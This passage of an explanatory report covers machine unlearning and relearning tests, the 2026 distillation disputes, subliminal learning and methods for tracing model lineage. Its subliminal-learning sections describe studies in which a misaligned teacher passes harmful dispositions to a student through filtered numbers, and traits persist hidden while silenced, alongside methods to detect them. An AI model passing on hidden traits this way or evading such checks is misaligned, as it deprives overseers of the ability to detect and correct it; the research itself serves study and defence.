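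Here $h_f$ and $h_r$ are the layer's activations on forget and retain texts, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets its size. After training, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the topic comes up, so they can't produce a useful answer. But the loss depends only on activations at the chosen layer, so training changes only the weights that help produce those activations and leaves the later layers unchanged.

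### The relearning test

A model that can no longer answer questions on a topic may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to use it. To tell these apart, researchers fine-tune the model briefly on the topic and measure how fast its performance returns.

Comparing how quickly the unlearned model and a retrained reference learn the removed topic shows whether some of the old knowledge was left. The retrained reference is a model trained from the start without the forget set, the data to be removed. If the unlearned model learns faster than the reference, some of the knowledge remained. The unlearned model's speed means little by itself, because any model can learn a topic it has never seen. A model trained only on English, for example, can learn Korean.

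A reference model retrained without the forget set is expensive, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that developers typically don't have one when they unlearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that doesn't need one. It splits the forget set into two groups of facts, chosen so that knowing one group helps as little as possible in inferring the other. The model unlearns both groups, is fine-tuned on the larger one, which has 80% of the facts, and is then tested on the rest. One of the datasets contains twentieth-century events and their dates. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help in guessing the year of another, so if the model's accuracy recovers on the dates left out of fine-tuning, those dates must still have been in its weights. The test comes from a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, in which, according to Xiao and colleagues,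 leading unlearning methods let models recover more than 88% of the knowledge.

### How forgotten material comes back

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can accidentally revive forgotten material, even if the new data contains none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that sentence structure shared between the new data and the forgotten material matters more than a shared topic, which an earlier benchmark had suggested was the main cause.

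They used a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Starting with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned all of them, they made it unlearn 10 authors. They then tested it on questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. Before the test, they fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless sets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
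- **Same form:** full-name questions about authors the model was supposed to remember.

The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, on a scale where 1 means identical text, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic questions. After the model had unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, training on the same-topic questions restored none of the names, even though those questions contained them. Training on the same-form questions restored names after a few updates.

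The answers all used nearly the same stock phrase before giving the name. Measurements of the loss showed that unlearning had raised the loss on these answers mostly by making the phrase improbable, with little effect on the name. So when fine-tuning on other authors made the phrase probable again, the model gave the forgotten names again too.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues also repeated the earlier benchmark, but trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any step. With these changes, in the Harry Potter part, training on "lorem ipsum"-style filler text restored the forgotten material about as well as training on text about Harry Potter.

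The proposed remedy is to have another model rewrite the forget questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, the names no longer came back. The model also retained more information about the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

This could be a serious problem for a buyer that uses unlearning to remove an acquired firm's logs from a model. An agent's logs have the same fields and similar sequences of tool calls in every file. If the buyer later fine-tunes the model on its own logs in the same format, it might unintentionally restore some of the firm's contribution.

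Sometimes a conversation is enough, with no further training. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on WMDP, a benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. When a model answered a biology question wrongly, they told it so and had it choose from the other three options. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The scores for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

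| Version of the model | First answer, biology | Second answer, if the first was wrong | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 60.3 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 36.8 | 55.2 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 33 | 25 |

The models that had unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO seemed at first to have no knowledge of biology, but they got most of their second answers right. (The original model's second score is lower because it got a second try only at the questions that were too hard for it the first time.) There was no retrained reference to compare with. One might also beat 33% by ruling out implausible options, but that is unlikely to explain scores above 60%.

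These two models scored barely above chance on every general-knowledge subject, so their training may have damaged how they chose a first answer instead of removing biology in particular. Versions also trained on a retain set did little better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low test score does not prove forgetting, but it is less clear how much it shows about knowledge of biology.

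RMU held up much better, though partly because the model had stopped responding to corrections. When Pan and Wang told it that an answer was wrong and let it choose freely, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original model. After a conversation that included questions on the forgotten topic, its score for general knowledge fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. RMU's scrambled activations from earlier in the conversation are still available when the model reads the next question, so they probably disrupt that answer as well.

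### A method that resists relearning better

Xiao and colleagues have an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to undo. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. These directions reflect patterns that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

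In a simplified mathematical model, they derive how much of the change along a direction relearning reverses after $T$ steps:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

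Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Training then has to act mainly on the minor directions, which recover slowly. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain blocks inside the network as unlike the originals as possible. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates themselves. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, again in per cent, were:

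| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

With the full combination, relearning restored very little, and the model kept almost all of its general knowledge. Results were similar for biology and the dates of events, where relearning raised accuracy from 22.8% to 26.4% and from 25.9% to 30.9%, respectively. But adding MCU to RMU alone made hardly any difference, so CIR accounts for much of the resistance to relearning.

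These are impressive results for a method that needs little compute. They depend on how much fine-tuning the test allows, because the formula predicts slow recovery along the minor directions, not permanent loss. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the model with a retrained reference. They also did not test whether the knowledge returns under prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, or after the weights are compressed to fewer bits.

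### Copying a model into new weights

All of these methods start from weights that contain the unwanted knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that was the problem, using two tasks. The models were small and trained from scratch, so the researchers could also train reference models without the unwanted knowledge.

The language task was to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The reference model had the same design but was trained only on the English. The arithmetic task was to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. Its reference model was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

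To give unlearning the best possible target, they trained the original model to copy the reference's outputs on both the forget set and the retain set. They also trained a second model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. They then fine-tuned both copies and the reference on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery for each. The copy trained from random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference, but the copy trained from the original weights relearned much faster, even though it had behaved almost exactly like the reference before fine-tuning.

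A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is $y = gk$, where $k$ is the stored knowledge and $g$ is a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output. The original model has $k = 5$ and $g = 1$, so it outputs 5. It is then trained, in small steps, to output 0. The squared error is initially five times as sensitive to the gate as to the knowledge, so training mostly closes the gate. Training stops at $g = 0$ and $k \approx 4.9$ because the error is then zero.

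A new model with both weights at 0.1 outputs 0.01, which is already close to 0, but it has no stored knowledge behind the gate. If both models are then trained to output 5, the suppressed model gets 90% of the way there about nine times as fast. The same presumably happens on a larger scale in a language model. A student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs cannot reach it.

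A developer that had a perfect reference model would use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with an imperfect teacher. They made the teacher by applying gradient difference, RMU or a third method, MaxEnt, to the original model. MaxEnt trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when it is given forget material. They then trained a student with random weights to copy the teacher on unlabelled text from the original training data. The teacher's predictions on Korean text were close to useless, so the student had little to learn from them.

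The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the retrained reference, but their resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic task, the teacher made with RMU solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, while the teacher made with MaxEnt solved 1.3% and 80%. The student that copied the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the one that copied the MaxEnt teacher.

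Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student at

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0 the student is the unlearned model, and with both parameters at 1 it is completely random. The student then copies the teacher until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once.

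More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. In the language task, an α of 0.2 noticeably increased resistance, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

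The evidence for larger models is weaker. On WMDP, with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, UNDO slowed relearning but reduced the average general-knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair, because they trained the model to imitate the teacher on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but no one has tested it by repairing a large model more fully.

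UNDO is most useful when the unwanted material is scattered through a huge dataset and nobody can find all of it. A buyer that has kept good records knows which files came from the acquired firm and can retrain without them. UNDO would take perhaps 20–40% less compute than retraining, but it would remove a whole capability, whereas the removal standard covers only what the firm's data contributed. If the buyer's model could already debug code before the deal, using UNDO to remove what the firm's data added would remove that earlier ability too.

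### Damage to related skills

Skills in a neural network overlap. Debugging uses much of what a model needs to write code, read documentation and plan a series of steps, so trying to remove debugging can make the model worse at all of these. Researchers call this entanglement.

Some of the damage in experiments comes from crude methods and is avoidable. When Xiao and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge, the model's general-knowledge score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. When they added CIR, the score fell only to 63.7%, and the model did about as badly on the biology questions as it had with RMU alone. Most of the general knowledge lost with RMU alone therefore didn't have to be lost to remove the biology.

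A broad test can also hide damage to closely related skills. MMLU averages over dozens of subjects, so a model could lose much of its harmless biology knowledge with little change in its overall score. To detect this, the tester has to check the subjects closest to the one being removed. A buyer removing a debugging agent's contribution would need to test code writing and code review separately.

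Lizzo and Heck's method, UNLEARN, is designed to protect related skills. It finds the directions in the weights that a task uses, estimates which of them a similar task also uses, and removes only the rest. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the model useful, but whatever the two tasks share stays, even if the model learned it from the data it is supposed to forget.

The retrained reference determines how much of the shared part should be removed. If the model learned to read error messages only from the acquired firm's logs, it should lose that skill, even if its other coding work gets worse as a result. Without a reference, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance is correct or means that too much was removed.

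Engineers could work much more precisely if they knew which mechanisms in a model produce which skill. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. But Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reported that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

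Lindsey attributes the change to present-day safety needs, such as a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so these decisions don't prove that the mechanisms are impossible to find. But if the specialists have put off a full account of how models work, a court should not expect a buyer to find and remove one firm's contribution to a debugging skill.

### When suppression is enough

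Researchers describe many of these experiments as unlearning, but the experiments have different goals. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers overuse the word. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset, with success judged against a model retrained without it. They want other names for making certain answers less likely, scrambling activations, replacing one fact with another, or training a model to refuse. In their view, WMDP measures how well a capability is suppressed, because it does not specify which training data's influence should be removed.

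In one example that closely resembles a forced separation, a developer trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model. The developer's model gets better at mathematics, and the developer later has to make the model unlearn the material. If the test measures only whether the model can still solve the problems in that dataset, a model can pass by refusing to answer them while keeping its improved mathematical ability. A proper test would use new problems and compare the results with those of a model that was never trained on the material.

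That comparison can also show that a model has forgotten too much. If the retrained model still answers some questions about the forgotten data correctly, a score of zero from the other model suggests that it was trained to avoid those questions.

Comparing ordinary outputs is not enough either. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, a model matched the reference almost perfectly, yet most of its old knowledge was still easy to recover. Yoon, Jun and No therefore recommend recovery tests as well, with the retrained model as the standard.

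Yoon, Jun and No fairly present a good case for withholding knowledge from users instead of removing it from the model. In many products the danger is that users will see something they shouldn't, such as private data or unsafe instructions. If the system reliably withholds that information, it may not matter whether it remains in the weights. Retraining the largest models is often too expensive to be realistic. A retrained model can also invent a plausible answer to fill a gap in its knowledge, when a refusal would be safer. Yoon, Jun and No agree that withholding information is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs, but they object to calling it unlearning.

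Suppression can protect information better than removal. Suppose a former customer of an AI company wants to keep its confidential prices from competitors. If the prices also appear in documents that the AI company may lawfully keep, a model retrained without the customer's data could still reveal them, but a filter could block them whatever their source. If the AI company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders can't fine-tune it to recover the prices.

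Suppression is much less reliable when the purpose is to deprive the company itself of a capability, because a buyer that has suppressed an acquired firm's debugging skill still holds the weights. The buyer can switch off a filter at any time, and it might undo the unlearning through routine fine-tuning without knowing. Suppression would then work only while the buyer cooperated and somebody checked each new version of the model. An authority might accept that as a temporary measure, but an order simply to "unlearn" the firm's data would not make clear whether suppression was enough. The order would need to name the reference model and the relearning test that the buyer's model has to pass.

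## Can distilled knowledge be taken out of the model that learned it?

A developer can train a reference model only if it knows which examples to leave out, and with distillation it often doesn't. The student learns from another model's answers, which may have passed through several companies before reaching the student's training data and may appear unrelated to the capability they teach.

### How the student learns

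A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a debugging agent has just reproduced a failure, and its model gives "edit" a probability of 70%, "search" 20% and "stop" 10%. The simplest kind of distillation samples text from this model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to make that text more probable. The loss is the same as for fine-tuning on logs. Because the sampled text will usually continue with "edit", the student needs many samples to learn that "search" is sometimes right too.

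If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, one example is enough to teach all three. Training then minimises

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The sum is zero only when the two match for every token. A company distilling its own model can do this, but an outsider who buys access to a commercial model usually gets little more than text.

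Either way, the student receives none of the teacher's weights, and it can have a different size and design. Deleting the teacher would therefore not change the student. Nobody can subtract the teacher from the student, as they could with a task vector, because the teacher's weights were never added to it. The teacher's owner keeps its own model and business, so the only question is whether what the student learned can be removed.

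### Deliberate distillation and contamination

In deliberate distillation, a developer chooses a teacher model, sends it tasks and saves its answers as training data. A model's outputs can also get into training data unintentionally, which is called contamination. For example, web pages increasingly contain text that models wrote, so a developer that trains on web pages also trains on some of that text.

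Purchased data is harder to classify. Companies known as transfer stations resell access to American models to users in China, and some sell logs of those users' requests and answers to model developers, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company SenseTime used conversations with Claude, bought from data vendors, for distillation. Another company might buy a mixed collection of coding conversations without knowing that Claude had written half of it. The model's supplier can't easily prevent such sales because it sees only the original customer. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes direct attacks as perhaps simple to stop and purchased conversations as much more elusive.

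An acquired firm's logs can be contaminated in the same way. Manus ran on other companies' models, so those models chose many of the actions in its logs. If a buyer trained a model on the logs, it would learn from both Manus's scaffold and the outside models. Removing the logs would deal with both influences, but the outside models' suppliers might have claims against the buyer even if Manus's owners had none.

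### The disputes of 2026

In 2026, several American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

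In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Uren reports. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers, including SenseTime and MiniMax. For the other five, Anthropic gave these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
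| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The two accusations against Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so their totals shouldn't be added. Anthropic said Alibaba had used the transcripts to help train three successive versions of its Qwen models. It also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training.

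On 8 September, US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), its article on the June accusation. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology. China also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese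 models, according to Martindale.

Anthropic doesn't really dispute Tian's point about the technique. It calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Its complaint is about fraud and lack of permission. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. But its accusations are specific, and other American companies and the government have made similar ones.

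Even if all of the figures are right, they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much their models learned from it. The steps Anthropic announced, such as banning accounts and showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, can limit further distillation but do not change a model that has already learned. An order against Alibaba could not reach every copy of its models either, because it has published the weights of at least some Qwen 3.5 models for anyone to download.

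### A trait hidden in numbers

In experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in Nature in April 2026, deleting the training examples that contained unwanted material was not enough to remove its influence. They called this effect subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers first give a model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask this teacher to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about owls. For comparison,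 a second student trains on numbers from a model without the instruction.

When Cloud and colleagues asked the students for their favourite animal, the first student named the teacher's favourite more often. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to behave harmfully. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026).

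The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues partly explained this by proving that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss used to give the teacher its trait.

A model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at 0, illustrates this. Its liking for owls is $w_1$, and its output on a number task is $w_1 + w_2$. Raising the teacher's $w_1$ to 1 gives it a liking for owls and also changes its output on the number task from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match that output. Since the two weights affect the task equally, training raises both to 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's liking for owls, though nothing in its training data was about owls.

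In a different model, the number task might depend on two weights that don't affect its preference for owls, so training it on the teacher's numbers would leave that preference unchanged. Real networks are far more complicated, and Cloud and colleagues say the mechanism needs more study, according to Nature Asia.

### How reliable the effect is

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in open models. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral-8B. It was also weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers. For some animals, students became less likely to choose the animal their teacher preferred.

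The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights instead of training an adapter. Another group also found the effect reliably only with adapters, but saw this as a clue to how it works rather than a sign that it is an artefact. If the effect is mostly limited to adapters, the buyer can easily remedy it by removing the adapter.

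Changing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, can also hide the trait without removing it, as Vo, Nguyen and colleagues show in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026). To study what happens when students become teachers, they fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. For each one, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers it generated, then used that model's numbers to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations.

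When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers. Yet for every question, its internal activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did.

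To check whether this difference mattered, they subtracted the original model's activations from each tenth-generation student's and added the result to the original model's activations as it generated text. At the strongest setting, still without the system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. So the student still had something that could produce the trait, even when its own answers didn't show it.

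These were three chains with one strong, harmless trait, and the researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. An earlier study by Roe and colleagues, which Vo and colleagues summarise, followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Hidden traits therefore don't seem to build up much from one generation to the next, but they may take a long time to fade completely.

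### Filtering an acquired dataset

How much hidden signals in the data matter to a buyer depends on what it has to remove. If a court orders it to remove all of an acquired firm's logs, the buyer can delete them by source, whatever they contain, as long as its records of where the data came from are complete.

Filtering by content is riskier. Suppose the buyer may keep the logs but wants its own model to be free of the agent's habit of recommending one cloud provider. It deletes every log that mentions a cloud provider and trains the model on the rest. The model might still pick up the habit if it and the agent were built from the same open model, which could easily be the case because many companies build on the same few.

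Using different base models reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one. But it also cites work in which traits passed between model families through filtered records of agents' actions, which are what the buyer would have.

Looking at individual examples doesn't help much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the teacher's list only about 53% of the time. If the trait is already known, a better method is to compare the probability a model assigns to each text with and without an instruction to have the trait. Liu and colleagues found that texts from a teacher with the trait score higher on this comparison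 on average. Individual texts can score high or low, so the method is better at flagging suspicious batches than at picking out every bad example.

Testing the finished model for the teacher's exact trait can also miss the problem. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how much the probability of each possible answer grew in the student. In 75% of cases, the probability of some other answer grew by a larger factor than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The buyer would therefore also need to test for recommendations of related products.

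But the models in these experiments passed on preferences and general dispositions. The experiments don't show that a model can learn to debug from unrelated numbers. Finding the examples that openly teach a skill is more important for depriving a buyer of it.

### Retraining, going back or suppressing

**Filtering and retraining** is the most thorough remedy. The developer removes everything the teacher wrote and trains the model again. As with a ban on training, the developer also has to remove examples that the teacher only graded or selected. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. Vo and colleagues' chains suggest that the developer should also remove text that earlier students wrote.

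**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** discards less training when the distillation was deliberate and came late, during fine-tuning. It discards more if the developer repeats the distillation for several versions. If Alibaba built each of its three Qwen versions on the previous one, its most recent checkpoint without the distilled knowledge would date from before Qwen 3.5.

**Suppression** keeps the current model, and researchers have developed promising methods for suppressing inherited traits. Liu and colleagues add a penalty during distillation that applies when the student moves too far in the direction of a known trait. In students trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But the developer has to know the trait in advance and apply the penalty while training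 the student.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find a trait that nobody has identified. They have the teacher write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare how the weights change. A trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the effect of a skill should depend on how much the task uses it.

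In a simplified case, three datasets might move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a coding skill. The method divides the average movement in each direction by its variance. The trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.02, so it scores 50. The skill has an average of 6 and a variance of about 10.7, so it scores about 0.56. The trait therefore stands out even though its average is much smaller. The developer can exaggerate the trait's direction to see what the trait is, then remove that direction from the weight changes. In tests with animal preferences, this suppressed the trait with almost no effect on the tasks.

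The method is meant to remove an unwanted side effect and keep the skill, so it works best when the tasks don't require the trait. A company whose model has been distilled without permission wants the skill itself removed, because that is what the other developer took.

### Why a skill is harder to delimit than facts

A tester can check whether a model has forgotten the dates of 100 events by asking about each one, but can't list every use of a skill like debugging or planning, because a model can apply the skill to problems that nobody has written yet. The skill may also affect the model's abilities well beyond the subjects in the training data. Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a leading model can help another model achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the exchanges used for training contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has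 an interest in stressing the dangers of distillation, but better general reasoning would plausibly help with many tasks.

It is also hard to say how much of a skill came from the teacher. Suppose a student scores 60% on a coding test before distillation and 75% afterwards. Its developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and the score rises to 85%. The teacher's contribution to that final score could be more or less than the 15 points gained from distillation. Without distillation, the same reinforcement learning might have taken the student from 60% to 80%, in which case the teacher contributed only 5 points. Or the student might have reached only 65%, because it rarely solved a problem and so earned few rewards to learn from, in which case the teacher contributed 20. The developer would have to retrain the model without the teacher's outputs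 to find out.

Suppressing the whole skill would avoid this calculation, but if the skill is general reasoning, little of the model's usefulness would remain.

A court could instead define the removal by data, ordering the developer to retrain without a particular set of exchanges and letting it keep whatever ability the new model has. The teacher's owner may be able to help, because a company that can count another developer's exchanges may also have kept copies of them. The developer could search its training data for matching text, but it would probably miss rewritten answers. The teacher's owner might also have no record linking the developer to conversations bought from a reseller. In both cases, the court would need other evidence of where the student's training data came from, which might include tests of the student.

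## Can anyone show which model or data a capability came from?

An order to retrain without another company's data works only if someone can show which models learned from that data. The developer's own records are the best evidence of a model's lineage, meaning the models and data it derives from. When those records are missing or in doubt, tests on the finished models can often reveal that one inherited weights from another. Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's answers, is much harder to detect unless the teacher's owner marked those answers in advance.

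Suppose a buyer fine-tunes model A on an acquired firm's debugging logs in January. In February it makes B, a compressed version of A that stores each weight with fewer bits. In March it merges A with another model to make C. In April it uses A to generate 50,000 practice problems with solutions and trains D on them. An order that named only A would miss B, C and D. An order against every model the buyer had made since the deal would also cover products made without the logs.

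### What records can establish

Good records would settle most of this. Dataset versions list the exact files in a dataset on a given date, so they show whether it included the firm's logs. Training logs link each run to the dataset version and starting weights it used. Checkpoint histories show which earlier model each saved model came from, and therefore which was the last one trained without the firm's data. A model inventory lists the products that use each model. Many defence contractors had to work this out for Claude after the Pentagon ordered its removal.

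An investigator can start from the firm's logs and follow the links forward to A, and from A to B and C. D is harder to trace. Its training log might correctly list a file of 50,000 practice problems, but if nobody recorded that A wrote them, the log won't connect D to A. Reading the file might not help either, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that looks unrelated to it. The buyer therefore has to record at the time which model wrote, graded or filtered each file.

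Public datasets show how easily these links get lost. Most new open datasets for fine-tuning rework older ones or contain answers from stronger models, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025). In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the documentation of 83 popular datasets, identify their sources, and then do the same for each source. This produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained about 38% of the problems in a mathematics test called Omni-Math. The problems had come in indirectly, through other datasets. But this method can't find undocumented sources.

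Records for models are often incomplete too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, 29.6% have a listed base model and 7.1% have listed training datasets. Many of the models without this information are probably abandoned experiments, since fewer than 8% of all the models had received a "like". Companies may also keep better records in private.

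Standard forms alone don't solve the problem. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets and licences. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that bills generated for Hugging Face models had all the required fields, but much of the AI-specific information was weak or missing. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) explains that these bills are hard to produce or audit because developers never recorded the necessary data.

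### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them directly. However, someone can defeat a simple comparison by shuffling the units inside a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the model computes. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that this shuffling does not affect.

It uses the fact that most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the input into a longer list of numbers, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a list of the original length, $d$. The method has four steps:

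1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Shuffling the units in between reorders the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other, and the changes cancel out in the product.
2. Remove the part that independently trained models also have. Training tends to build up similar values along the diagonal of $M$, so the method subtracts their average from each diagonal entry:

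$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

3. Measure how similar each block's $R$ in one model is to each block's $R$ in the other, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Then pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Average the similarity of the pairs, and call the models related if the result is higher than for any model known to be independent.

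A small example shows why the second step matters. Suppose two unrelated models have these products:
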